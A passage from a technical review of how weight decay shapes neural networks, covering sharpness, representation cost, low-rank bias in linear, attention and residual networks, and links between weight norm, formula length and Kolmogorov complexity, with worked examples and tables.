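| One layer, squared error | None, so c = 0 | The formula for a quadratic loss gives no change |
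| Several layers, squared error, no normalisation | Lowers sharpness, so c is positive | Sharpness rises more slowly, and in the fully connected network it levels off lower |
| Cross-entropy, most examples already correct | Makes predictions less confident and raises sharpness, so c is negative | Sharpness is higher at the end of training |
| Scale-invariant weights | Raises sharpness as 1/‖w‖², so c = −2S | Ordinary sharpness is higher, or stays near 2/η, and spherical sharpness can fall |

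This covers only the direct effect of weight decay. Decay also changes the path that training takes. At the edge of stability, the oscillations in training can cancel the direct effect, so that the learning rate determines the sharpness. In the convolutional network of Saether and colleagues, for example, decay slowed the rise in sharpness but left its final level almost unchanged.

Glowacki trained transformers with layer normalisation on a cross-entropy loss. Both the normalisation and the loss make c negative in the settings above, so stronger decay would probably have raised the largest eigenvalue that Glowacki measured.

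*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) used a different measure of curvature, the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, which shows how strongly the loss curves downward in the direction where it does so most. In networks learning two tasks at once, this eigenvalue reached about −17 with weight decay λ = 0.1 and about −63 with λ = 1. The networks passed through more strongly curved regions during training when decay was stronger, but this does not show how sharp the final solutions were.

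Evidence from large models is scarce. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) notes that most studies of sharpness use networks with no more than around 10 million weights, because computing the largest eigenvalue takes many passes through the network. For large language models, it uses critical sharpness, a proxy that takes less computation and relies on the link between curvature and unstable training. The experiments above do not establish how weight decay affects sharpness in large language models.

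## How a small weight norm leads to few neurons and low rank

Small weights can make a network simpler even if the loss gets no flatter. If we compare functions instead of weight settings, we can predict that weight decay leads to fewer active neurons and weight matrices of lower rank.

### Representation cost

Many weight settings compute the same function, as the rescaling of ReLU layers showed. Ongie and Parhi (2026) point out in *Representation Costs in Data Science* that the weights behind one function can therefore be arbitrarily large. The L2 penalty differs between these settings and is lowest for the one with the smallest norm.

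The representation cost R(f) is the smallest squared weight norm with which a given architecture can compute the function f. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, defines it relative to a set of inputs, so that the network has to match f only there. If training finds the lowest penalised loss, it also finds the cheapest weights for whatever function it ends up with. Minimising the penalised loss over weights is then the same as minimising, over functions,

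L(f) + (λ/2)R(f)

Weight decay favours functions that the network can represent with a small weight norm. These functions differ between architectures, and this preference applies only to weights whose size affects the output.

### Two weights in a row

Suppose the network's output depends on two weights only through their product c = uv. Because (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative,

(u² + v²)/2 ≥ |uv| = |c|

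and the two sides are equal when |u| = |v|. For c = 2, the weights 2 and 1 give 2.5 on the left, while two weights of about 1.41 give 2. The representation cost is therefore 2|c|, and an L2 penalty on the two factors acts as an L1 penalty, λ|c|, on their product.

Replacing a single weight w with a product c = uv changes where training settles under weight decay. With λ = 0.5 and loss (w − 3)², the single weight settles at 2.4, and the product that replaces it settles at 2.75. With loss (w − 0.1)², the single weight settles at 0.08 and the product at exactly zero. A Gaussian prior on u and v gives the same MAP estimate of c as a Laplace prior on c.

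The penalty takes this form only once the two weights are equal in size, and weight decay drives them toward equality. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to c, a small gradient step changes both u² and v² by about −2ηguv, so their difference stays nearly the same. Decay then multiplies the difference by about 1 − 2ηλ each step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the difference falls by 63% every 10,000 steps. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves the corresponding result for products of matrices, so the pressure toward an L1 penalty can begin long before training converges.

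### Networks with one hidden layer

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, neuron k has incoming weights w_k, a bias b_k and an output weight a_k:

f(x) = Σ a_k max(0, w_k·x + b_k)

The output weight a_k and the norm ‖w_k‖ can trade off in the same way as u and v. The balance that minimizes the L2 penalty makes it λ times the sum of |a_k|‖w_k‖ over all neurons. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) uses an equivalent form, in which every neuron's incoming weights have norm 1 and the penalty is the sum of the absolute output weights. Both forms are L1 penalties on whole neurons, so they can remove a neuron completely.

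Merging neurons can also lower the penalty. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are always positive and the network has to compute x₁ + x₂. Two neurons that each take one input give a sum of 1 + 1 = 2. A single neuron that takes both gives √2, or about 1.41.

However, the penalty does not depend directly on the number of neurons. If a neuron with |a|‖w‖ = 2 splits into two identical neurons with |a|‖w‖ = 1 each, the sum is still 2. So when both layers decay and the weights are balanced, Hinton's twin neurons, each with half the weight, have the same penalty as one neuron. Savarese and colleagues show that with N training examples, at least one of the best solutions uses no more than N + 1 neurons, however wide the network is. Other solutions with the same penalty can use many more.

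For functions of a single input, Savarese and colleagues worked out the cost exactly. Each ReLU neuron adds one kink to the function, at the input where the neuron switches on, and the slope changes there by |a||w|. Adding up the neurons gives the total change in slope. If the biases carry no penalty, half the representation cost is

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total change in slope, and the other term matters for functions that are steep at both ends. The line f(x) = x has no bends, but a network needs two neurons to represent it, one for each half, so the formula gives 2. A ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1 and then levels off also gives 2, because its slope changes by 1 twice. If the ramp climbs over an interval of length 0.1, the formula gives 20.

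Joining neighbouring data points with straight lines always gives one of the perfect fits with the smallest weight penalty. Savarese and colleagues fitted 10 points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden neurons, using λ = 0.00001. Both networks reached the lowest possible penalty, 4.35, but they computed different functions. A slope that changes by 1 at a single kink has the same penalty as one that changes by 0.1 at each of ten kinks, so the penalty limits the total change in slope but not the number of neurons that produce it. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) cites a proof that penalising the biases as well makes the perfect fit with the smallest penalty unique.

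Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the formula to several inputs. With d inputs, the minimum weight norm needed to represent a function depends on its derivatives of order d + 1 instead of its second derivative. They prove that this norm is finite if the function's derivatives up to some order above d + 1 have finite integrals, which is a much stronger smoothness requirement for 100 inputs than for one.

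### Depth and singular values

Adding layers strengthens the preference for concentrated solutions. The simplest case is a linear network, which has no nonlinear functions between its layers, so that its L weight matrices multiply to a single matrix A. The rank of A is the number of its singular values σ_i, or stretching factors, that are not zero. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, state the result for hidden layers that are wide enough. The least total of the squared weights over all layers is

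L × (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

Each singular value σ is a product of L factors, one per layer. The sum of the factors' squares is smallest when each factor equals σ^(1/L). At depth 2, adding this minimum over all singular values gives twice their sum. The sum of the singular values is called the nuclear norm, and it plays the same role for matrices as the L1 penalty does for single weights.

The table below compares a rank-1 matrix with singular values (2, 0) to a rank-2 matrix with singular values (1, 1).

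| Depth L | Cost of (2, 0) | Cost of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 20 |

A single matrix has a smaller squared norm when its weight is spread out, like the weights (1, 1) in the valley example. With three or more layers, the rank-1 matrix can be built with a smaller total squared norm. In very deep networks, σ^(2/L) is close to 1 for every nonzero singular value σ, so the smallest possible total is close to L times the rank.

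The penalty lowers the rank even at depth 2, where the two matrices tie. Kobayashi and colleagues showed this for a two-layer linear network trained with squared error on uncorrelated inputs. The penalty reduces each singular value s of the unpenalised solution to s − λ, or to zero if s is below λ. If those singular values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and λ = 0.5, they become 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the rank falls from 5 to 3. If the network is a single matrix, the same penalty divides every singular value by 1 + λ, so the smallest becomes 0.13 and the rank stays at 5.

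Above depth 2, weight decay can shrink small weights to zero even when larger weights would give a lower penalised loss. Suppose the output is a product of three weights, with loss (uvw − 3)² and λ = 0.5. The penalised loss is lowest when each weight is about 1.41. But if all three start at 0.05, the loss pushes each one up with a strength of 0.015 and decay pulls it down with a strength of 0.025, so they shrink to zero. Similarly, once decay has made a singular value of a deep linear network small enough, the loss gradient can be too weak to make it grow again.

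Ongie and Parhi proved that depth has a similar effect in ReLU networks. With more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, the average of two functions can have a larger L2 penalty than either of them. A linear network of depth 4 shows why. The matrices with diagonals (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have a penalty of 5.7, but their average, with diagonal (1, 1), has a penalty of 8. This cannot happen with a norm, so the L2 penalty on a deep network is not equivalent to any norm on the functions it computes.

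### The same exponent in the prior

A Gaussian prior on the weights has a matching effect on the neurons. Vladimirova and colleagues considered a network whose weights are all independent Gaussians and asked how a single neuron's activity is distributed for a fixed input. In the first hidden layer it is Gaussian. For a neuron in layer ℓ, before or after its nonlinearity, the probability of an activity larger than u falls off roughly as

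exp(−u^(2/ℓ)/K)

for some constant K. This is a Gaussian tail at ℓ = 1, an exponential one at ℓ = 2, and a heavier one in every further layer.

The exponent 2/ℓ also appears in the representation cost. A large activity in layer ℓ requires a large product of ℓ weights, and the most probable way to get one is for all ℓ weights to be moderately large. The joint density of ℓ equal weights with product u is exp(−ℓu^(2/ℓ)/(2σ²)), up to a constant. A product of two Gaussian weights is more than five standard deviations from zero about 1 time in 460, compared with 1 in 1.7 million for a single Gaussian weight.

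Vladimirova and colleagues interpret this as a penalty on the neurons that changes with depth, from L2 in the first layer to L1 in the second and |u|^(2/ℓ) in layer ℓ. They checked the tails by drawing 100,000 sets of weights for a 100-layer network whose width fell from 1,000 neurons to 10. Activity in the last layer had an extremely flat distribution, as the theorem predicts.

The result requires a nonlinearity that, like ReLU, grows without limit in at least one direction. It describes each neuron separately, and Vladimirova and colleagues leave open how the neurons in a layer depend on one another. They note that in very wide networks, with suitably scaled prior variances, the activities approach a Gaussian distribution. The heavy tails are therefore a property of the prior in networks of limited width, and weaker evidence than the cost formulas about what a trained network will look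 like.

### Forgetting the starting weights

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each step, provides another route to low rank. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, use the fact that the gradient for one example in a fully connected layer is a matrix of rank 1. A batch of B examples therefore adds a matrix of rank at most B. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks both the earlier updates and the random starting weights, which usually have full rank. After n steps, the weights are the sum of the starting weights, shrunk exponentially, and a matrix of rank at most nB.

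In our notation, their theorem puts the normalised weight matrix within a distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

B log(2/ε)/(ηλ)

provided that the weight norm settles down. For a convolutional layer, the bound grows by a factor equal to the number of image patches. It holds for any data and any width, but it is loose. With B = 128, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, it allows a rank of about 7.7 million, which is far more than the width of any layer. Galanti and colleagues got below the width with a fully connected network of 10,000 neurons per layer by using batches of 6 and strong decay. At ε = 0.3, the bound for that network is about 7,100.

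Their experiments show the effect much more clearly than the bound does. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data and changed one setting at a time. They measured a matrix's rank by counting the singular values larger than 0.1% of the largest one. The average rank fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay (λ = 0), batch size had little effect on the rank. Other architectures, including a small vision transformer, gave similar results.

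Forgetting may matter most in layers with batch normalisation, such as those of ResNet-18. The size of the weights does not affect the function there, so the argument from representation cost does not apply. Forgetting still works because it changes the ratios between a matrix's singular values as well as their size.

Among ResNet-18 networks that fitted the training data perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and better test accuracy. But smaller batches also make training noisier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. Galanti and colleagues call the effect of low rank on generalisation marginal and think that generalisation probably does not require it.

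### Attention layers

Transformers contain products of two matrices with no nonlinearity in between. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, as do the value and output matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that an L2 penalty on two such factors has the same local minima as a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, if the rank of the product is limited to what the factors allow.

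They tested this with AdamW, to which the proof does not directly apply. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of the sum. They trained language models with 125 million weights on 10 billion tokens and set weight decay separately for the attention and feed-forward layers. Stronger decay on the attention layers clearly lowered the rank of both products. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

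The models' performance followed a different pattern. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower values are better. With feed-forward decay fixed at λ = 0.1, raising attention decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered perplexity from 11.72 to 11.67, but raising it further to 0.25 increased perplexity to 11.70. With attention decay fixed at λ = 0.1, raising feed-forward decay from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52. Most of the benefit of decay therefore came from the feed-forward layers, whereas the theorem predicts low rank in the attention layers.

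Kobayashi and colleagues also examined the published weights of the 7-billion-weight language model LLaMA 2. In its attention layers, the paired matrices had nearly equal row norms, and the nuclear norm of each product almost matched half the sum of the squared weights. So by the end of training, the L2 penalty was nearly equal to a nuclear-norm penalty on the products. This does not show that the products had low rank, because the two penalties also coincide for balanced matrices of full rank.

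Han and colleagues found that in more modern language models, the usual λ = 0.1 left the attention products with nearly full rank. Raising λ to 1 cut the rank of the key-query product by about half, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that weight decay lowers rank. But the nearly full rank at λ = 0.1 suggests that ordinary training does not push large models far toward low rank.

Weight decay multiplies every singular value of a matrix by 1 − ηλ at each step. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) instead subtracts ηλ from each singular value. With ηλ = 0.001, ordinary decay shrinks singular values of 10 and 0.1 by 0.1% each, while subtraction shrinks the larger by 0.01% and the smaller by 1%. The new step approximates a nuclear-norm penalty on each matrix directly, without relying on products of weight matrices.

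They measured effective rank, which equals k for a matrix with k equal singular values and is lower when a few values dominate. In a language model with 257 million weights, spectral decay with λ = 0.7 made the average effective rank 2.17 times smaller than it was without decay and raised the validation loss by 1.1%. They then compressed models with 500 million weights by replacing each matrix with a product of two thinner ones, which loses less when the matrix is close to low rank. When they allowed the loss to rise by up to 4%, they could shrink the models trained with spectral decay by a factor of 1.89, compared with 1.14 for those trained with ordinary decay.

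Spectral decay also made it harder for networks to memorise wrong labels. Andriianov and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 MNIST digits after replacing 60% of the labels at random. At the end of training, accuracy on clean test images was up to 17.8 percentage points higher with spectral decay than with an L2 penalty. In the same test on four text-classification tasks with the language model BERT, the gain was at most 4.6 points. In these experiments, a penalty aimed at rank reduced overfitting more than one aimed at the weight norm. However, training ran for a fixed time, and early stopping might have narrowed the gap.

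### Collapse in regression networks

The clearest comparison of training with and without weight decay comes from networks that predict numbers. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) calls a layer collapsed if it contains only information about the target. The layer's activations then lie in a space with the same number of dimensions as the target, and the strongest directions of its weight matrix line up with that space.

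They trained ResNet-18 on 40,000 images from a driving simulator to predict speed and steering angle, with λ = 0, 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005. Only the network with the strongest decay collapsed. Its weight matrices also had lower stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The networks with weaker decay also had low training and test loss, so good predictions on this task did not require collapse.

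On artificial data, networks with λ = 0.001 collapsed but had higher training and test losses than networks with less decay. Rangamani and Unal cite a theorem that, in a simplified model, all weights go to zero if decay exceeds the size of the signal in the targets. Similarly, the two-layer linear network drops every singular value below λ.

In one dataset, the low rank of the collapsed layers also reflected real structure in the task. The four targets are repeated measurements of the same program's running time, so they carry about one dimension of information. The activities in the collapsed layers had a stable rank of about one, rather than four.

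### Low rank without decay

Some low-rank effects appear in training without any penalty. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, trained fully connected networks on artificial data with 32 inputs and 4 classes, using plain gradient descent. In networks with smooth activations, most of the change in each weight matrix took place in a subspace of about 8 dimensions, twice the number of classes. The first layer's weights changed only slowly in the other 24 directions, but noticeably faster in networks with ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. The paper's theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, a fixed output layer and a squared-error loss.

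In these networks the change in the weights has low rank, but the weights themselves need not, because they keep their random starting values in the other directions. Decay would remove those values, as it removes the parts of a linear network's weights that the data don't determine. This suggests that the task and the gradient steps produce a low-rank signal, and decay removes the full-rank random starting values.

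Training with cross-entropy can produce this effect without weight decay. Jacot points out that the representation cost also describes the bias of networks trained on such losses without a penalty. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, and the loss falls fastest for functions that separate the classes widely at a given weight norm. Galanti and colleagues cite a proof that when deep linear networks are trained this way on classes that a straight boundary can separate, every layer approaches rank 1. Kobayashi and colleagues cite other work in which small starting weights lead deep linear networks to low rank.

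Weight decay is therefore needed for only some of these effects. With squared error, the penalty itself produces the sum over neurons and the nuclear norm, and it also makes SGD forget the starting weights. In a classifier, decay may only speed up or strengthen a tendency that cross-entropy already creates, so low rank in a trained network does not by itself show that decay caused it.

### What low rank implies about the function

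If the first weight matrix has rank r, the output depends on only r linear combinations of the inputs. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* shows how weight decay can lead to such functions when linear layers are added below the ReLU layer. The penalty then depends on the singular values of the combined matrix raised to a power below 2, which favours dependence on one or a few directions.

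Low rank also reduces some upper bounds on how many examples a network needs. Ledent and colleagues prove that a network of width W and depth L, with weight matrices of rank r, needs at most about WrL² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With W = 1,000 and L = 10, reducing the rank from 1,000 to 10 lowers this bound from 100 million to 1 million. Real networks often need far fewer examples than these bounds.

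A weight matrix's low rank may reflect only the training inputs. Ledent and colleagues note that if a layer's training inputs span r dimensions, some matrix of rank r gives the same outputs on them as the layer's full weight matrix. The rank-r matrix's norm is no larger, so weight decay favours it. But the two matrices can give different outputs on a new input outside those dimensions.

Rank also doesn't limit how a function behaves along the directions it uses. A network with a single input has a first weight matrix of rank 1 whatever it computes, and with enough neurons its output can rise and fall a thousand times. By the total-curvature formula, such a function needs a very large weight norm despite the matrix's low rank. Conversely, a linear layer that copies 1,000 inputs to its outputs has rank 1,000 but can be described in a few words.

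## Whether the smallest weights give the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and it is a more general measure of simplicity than rank. If the network with the smallest weight norm also had the shortest program, weight decay would favour simple functions in this general sense.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior in which a function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit in its shortest program halves its probability. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes two well-known problems with this prior: it depends on the programming language, and no algorithm can compute it. Predictions from priors based on different languages converge as the data grow, but with little data, which functions count as simple can depend on the choice of language.

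### Logical formulas and ternary weights

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied a network whose weight norm has an exact meaning. The network computes a Boolean function with a single output bit, and its first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. It first appeared in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025).

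An OR of ANDs can express any Boolean function. For example, the majority of three bits is 1 if at least two of them are 1:

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₃)

Each AND is a clause, and each variable in it, negated or not, is a literal. This formula has three clauses and six literals, and no shorter OR of ANDs computes the same function.

In Mingard's network, each hidden neuron computes one clause. An incoming weight is 1 if the variable appears unnegated in the clause, −1 if it appears negated and 0 if it is absent. The bias is 1 minus the number of weights equal to 1. For the clause x₁ AND x₂, the neuron's activity is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds up the hidden activities and returns 1 if the total is positive, so it computes the OR of the clauses. An optional sign flip negates the whole formula.

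Every formula therefore corresponds to one setting of the weights, apart from the order of the neurons. Each non-zero weight has a square of 1, so the squared norm of the first layer equals the number of literals. The smallest squared norm that lets the first layer compute a function is the length of the function's shortest formula, which is 6 for the majority function. A formula that lists all four input combinations with a majority of ones, using three literals for each, computes the same function with a squared norm of 12.

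Formula length is a narrower measure than Kolmogorov complexity. The parity of k bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Its shortest formula has 2^(k−1) clauses with k literals each, because no two clauses can merge. For 7 bits that is 448 literals, but a program can compute parity with a short loop that flips its answer whenever it reads a 1.

### Decay in the ternary network

Gradient descent cannot train weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1, so Mingard used a sampling method, Metropolis–Hastings. It repeatedly proposes a random change to the weights, accepts it if the penalised loss falls, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that shrinks the more the loss rises. He trained a network with 128 hidden neurons on functions of 7 bits, which have 128 possible inputs. He used 16, 32, 64 or 96 of the inputs for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over ten random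 splits.

Without decay, the network eventually learned parities of up to 4 bits, and its weight norm stayed high. It never did better than chance on parities of 6 and 7 bits. With decay (λ = 0.01), the norm was much lower and test accuracy improved on parities of up to 4 bits, but not on longer ones. For 4-bit parity, test accuracy reached 89% without decay and 100% with it. The network trained with decay found the shortest formula, which has eight clauses. A greedy search that changes one weight at a time, and so is closer to gradient descent, gave similar learning curves.

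Mingard also searched exhaustively for the shortest formula that fits each training set, which gives the best result that minimising the norm could achieve. On parities of up to 4 bits, sampling with decay came close to that result.

Minimising the norm does not help with 7-bit parity, where more training data made test accuracy worse. Flipping any one bit of an input changes its parity, so all seven neighbours of an input have the opposite label. Suppose all the neighbours of a held-out input are in the training set. If the held-out input has label 1 and its neighbours have label 0, covering it would take a separate clause of seven literals that fitting the training data does not require, so the shortest formula wrongly labels it 0. If the held-out input has label 0 and its neighbours have label 1, a clause that covers both it and one neighbour has six literals instead of seven, so the shortest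 formula usually wrongly labels it 1.

Mingard explains the results by arguing that decay multiplies the posterior probability of a function by about e^(−λF), where F is the length of its shortest formula, and that beyond 4 bits this factor can no longer make up for the function's tiny probability without decay. But at λ = 0.01 the factor is 0.73 for 4-bit parity, which is too close to 1 to explain such a large improvement. In the sampling rule as he prints it, one more non-zero weight makes a network only 1% less probable. This penalty would lower the share of non-zero weights among randomly drawn ternary weights only from 66.7% to 66.4%.

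The much larger drop in the norm suggests that the sampler multiplied the penalty by 1,000, as it did the loss. If so, it was minimising the share of training examples the network got wrong plus 0.01 for every non-zero weight in both layers. A network that always gives the same answer needs no non-zero weights and gets about half of a parity's examples wrong, so its total is about 0.5.

| Bits in the parity | Literals in the shortest formula | Non-zero weights in both layers | Penalty at 0.01 each |
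|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 32 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 80 | 96 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 192 | 224 | 2.24 |
| 7 | 448 | 512 | 5.12 |

The penalty passes 0.5 between 4 and 5 bits, the same point where decay stopped helping. Beyond 4 bits, the constant answer has a lower penalised loss than the correct formula. This suggests that the limit depends on λ, and a smaller λ might move it.

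The experiments cover one small architecture, and Mingard says his algorithms do not capture all the properties of gradient descent or Adam. Finding the shortest formula is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds the smallest norm, even in this simple network.

### Circuits and residual networks

Circuits are a more compact language than ORs of ANDs, because a gate can reuse the results of earlier gates. The exclusive OR of two bits takes four AND, OR and NOT gates, so a chain of six exclusive ORs computes 7-bit parity with 24 gates. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) relates the size of the smallest circuit for a function to the weights of a residual network (ResNet), in which each layer adds its output to a running vector.

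If a function's outputs are real numbers, a circuit can only approximate it, so Jacot asks how fast the smallest circuit grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. If its size grows as ε^(−γ), a larger γ means a harder function. He focuses on functions with γ above 2, and estimates from published error curves that γ is about 18 for large language models.

The threshold of 2 comes from random sampling, where reaching an error of ε takes about ε^(−2) samples. To approximate a sum of many functions, a circuit can compute a random selection of them and average the results. When γ is above 2, this averaging adds little to the circuit size needed to compute the functions. Jacot uses this to define a complexity measure based on circuit size, and proves that the complexity of a sum is at most a constant times the total complexity of its parts, however many parts there are. The set of functions with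 low complexity is therefore nearly convex, which suggests that a gradual method like gradient descent might be able to search it.

For the network, he multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output depends on it, and adds up the results:

R = |w₁| × |∂f/∂w₁| + |w₂| × |∂f/∂w₂| + …

Here |∂f/∂w_i| is the typical size of the slope of the output with respect to weight i, and R is a weighted L1 norm. R is related to circuit size because a network with small R can be approximated by one with few connections, which has a small circuit. If we delete connections at random, making those with a larger term in R more likely to survive, and enlarge the remaining weights so that each weight keeps the same average value, about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the output within ε of the original. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 connections, no matter how large the original network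 was.

This argument treats the output as a linear function of the weights. Jacot's theorem needs a more complicated R, which is still a weighted L1 norm. He also proves the converse, that functions with small circuits have ResNets with small R, by building a ResNet that interpolates between the circuit's values on a grid. Both directions also involve the smoothness of the function.

The two bounds do not quite match. Turning a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so minimising R guarantees only a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the guaranteed one could have up to about a million.

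Weight decay does not minimise R. Suppose a network's output is cx, where c is the product of its L weights and x typically has size 1. Each weight then contributes |c| to R, so R = L|c| however the product is divided among the weights. The smallest possible squared norm of the weights is L|c|^(2/L). The two are equal for L = 2, but for L = 4 and c = 16, R is 64 and the smallest squared norm is 16. Jacot did not use the L2 norm because, for a deep network, it lacks the near-convexity that his argument needs.

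His theorem also doesn't show that training finds the smallest R. No known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit is much better than brute force. Jacot hopes to prove that gradient descent can find an approximate solution, but he still needs a convex measure that is easy to differentiate and has similar bounds.

A circuit also needs a separate gate for every operation, so it needs 1,000 copies of the body of a loop that runs 1,000 times. Jacot notes that the smallest circuit is a worse guide than the shortest program for tasks whose running time is much longer than their description.

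### Looped transformers and program length

Musat connects the weight norm directly to program length, using a transformer that can run loops. The network applies the same layer to its input over and over. After each pass it gains one extra position, which serves as memory, and it can output a symbol or stop. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and is no larger than a fixed maximum. The theorem holds for every function that a program can compute on every input. If K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the smallest squared weight norm of any such network that computes it satisfies

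‖w‖²/δ² ~ K/log₂K

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The proof turns a network into a program, and then a program into a network.

Suppose a network has Z non-zero weights. A program can compute the same function using these weights and a fixed-length simulator. Neurons whose incoming weights are all zero do nothing, so the program can leave them out, and each remaining weight matrix has at most Z rows and Z columns. The program lists the non-zero weights row by row, with about log₂Z bits for the column of each weight, or about 10,000 bits in total for 1,000 weights. The row lengths and weight values take a number of extra bits that grows only in proportion to ‖w‖²/δ². The shortest program is no longer than this one, so a function of complexity K needs at least about K/log₂K non-zero weights, each of which adds at least δ² to the squared norm.

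Musat turns a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the positions of the non-zero weights. A single non-zero entry in a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be in about a million positions, so its position can encode 20 bits. With k non-zero entries in a b × b matrix, each entry encodes at least log₂(b²/k) bits.

The network reads this matrix one entry at a time. Two counters track the current row and column, and on each pass the network writes one entry into its memory and advances the counters. Reading takes about 11b further weights. For a program of n bits, Musat sets b = n/(log₂n)², so that as n grows, the number of weights used for reading becomes negligible compared with the number used for storage. Another part of the network then runs the stored program by simulating a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This part is the same size for every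 program.

The theorem describes a limit, and Musat's construction approaches it very slowly. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂K is about 50,000. His construction uses about 375,000 non-zero weights to store the program and 28,000 to read it, about eight times as many in total. The gap in the squared norm is far larger. If δ is 0.01, the limiting formula gives 5, but the stored weights add about 38 and the reading circuit adds about 23,000, because most of its weights have size 1. In this construction, the stored weights add more to the squared norm than the reading circuit only for programs longer than about 2^90,000 bits. A better construction might close part of the gap, but the theorem gives no guarantee for programs of realistic length.

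### From the theorem to weight decay

Musat proves the theorem for the sum of |w_i|^p with any p of at least 1, replacing δ² with δ^p, so it isn't specific to the L2 norm or the Gaussian prior. The stored weights in his construction all have size δ, so in the limit every such sum is proportional to the number of non-zero weights. The L1 penalty of a Laplace prior would therefore favour short programs just as much.

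This counting depends on the fixed precision. A nonzero weight on Musat's grid must have a magnitude of at least δ. Networks usually train with floating-point numbers, which are more closely spaced near zero, so weight decay can make a weight thousands of times smaller without removing it. The decay step would also fail on the grid, because with ηλ = 0.00003 it shrinks a weight by 0.003%, and rounding to the nearest multiple of δ would undo the change.

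The equivalence covers only the smallest possible norm, and Musat does not discuss whether training reaches it. No algorithm can find this norm in every case, because one that did would also give a reliable estimate of K for every function, which no program can do. Part of the difficulty is that a smaller network may still be running, with no way to tell whether it will ever stop.

Weight decay also needs the right strength. Musat writes the objective as the negative log-likelihood of the whole dataset in bits, plus λ‖w‖². He compares the function that minimises this with the one that minimises the negative log-likelihood plus K, the MAP estimate under Solomonoff's prior. The second sum is the length of a message like Hinton and van Camp's, with a program in place of the weights. If the shortest such message has C bits, λ has to be close to log₂C/δ². The message length for the network's function,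 divided by C, then approaches 1 as the task becomes more complex.

If C is 2 million bits, a single weight of size δ must add about 21 bits to the objective. The Gaussian prior's standard deviation must then be less than a fifth of δ, the smallest weight the grid allows. For δ = 0.01, that is about 0.002. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.0005 and 50,000 examples, the standard deviation was 0.2, which makes the penalty on a weight of 0.01 about 12,000 times too weak. A rough guess at C is enough to find the right λ, since doubling C only raises the 21 bits to 22.

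Even with the right λ, the guarantee is about the total length, not which function the network learns. If the total is 1% above a minimum of a million bits, it is 10,000 bits too long. If the whole excess comes from a longer program, Solomonoff's prior makes the learned function 2^10,000 times less probable than the best one. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising certain objectives designed for transformers achieves optimal compression up to an additive constant, in the limit of unlimited model resources. Musat's ratio guarantee is weaker, but it applies to a standard penalty.

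One of Musat's results covers any network of this kind that fits its training data perfectly and stops on every input, even if its norm isn't the smallest possible. If all the network's non-zero weights have size δ, then with high probability the share of new examples it gets wrong is below about Z log₂Z/N, plus a smaller term with an unspecified constant. With 50,000 such weights and 10 million training examples, the bound is just under 8% before adding the smaller term. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of weights, so a very large network can have a low bound if nearly all its weights are exactly zero. Ordinary weight decay rarely produces that many zeros.

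### Random weights

Earlier abstracts of Musat's paper stated that weight decay induces a prior matching Solomonoff's. The November 2026 version limits this claim to the global optimum. It also reports partial negative results on whether networks with random weights favour short programs in the same way.

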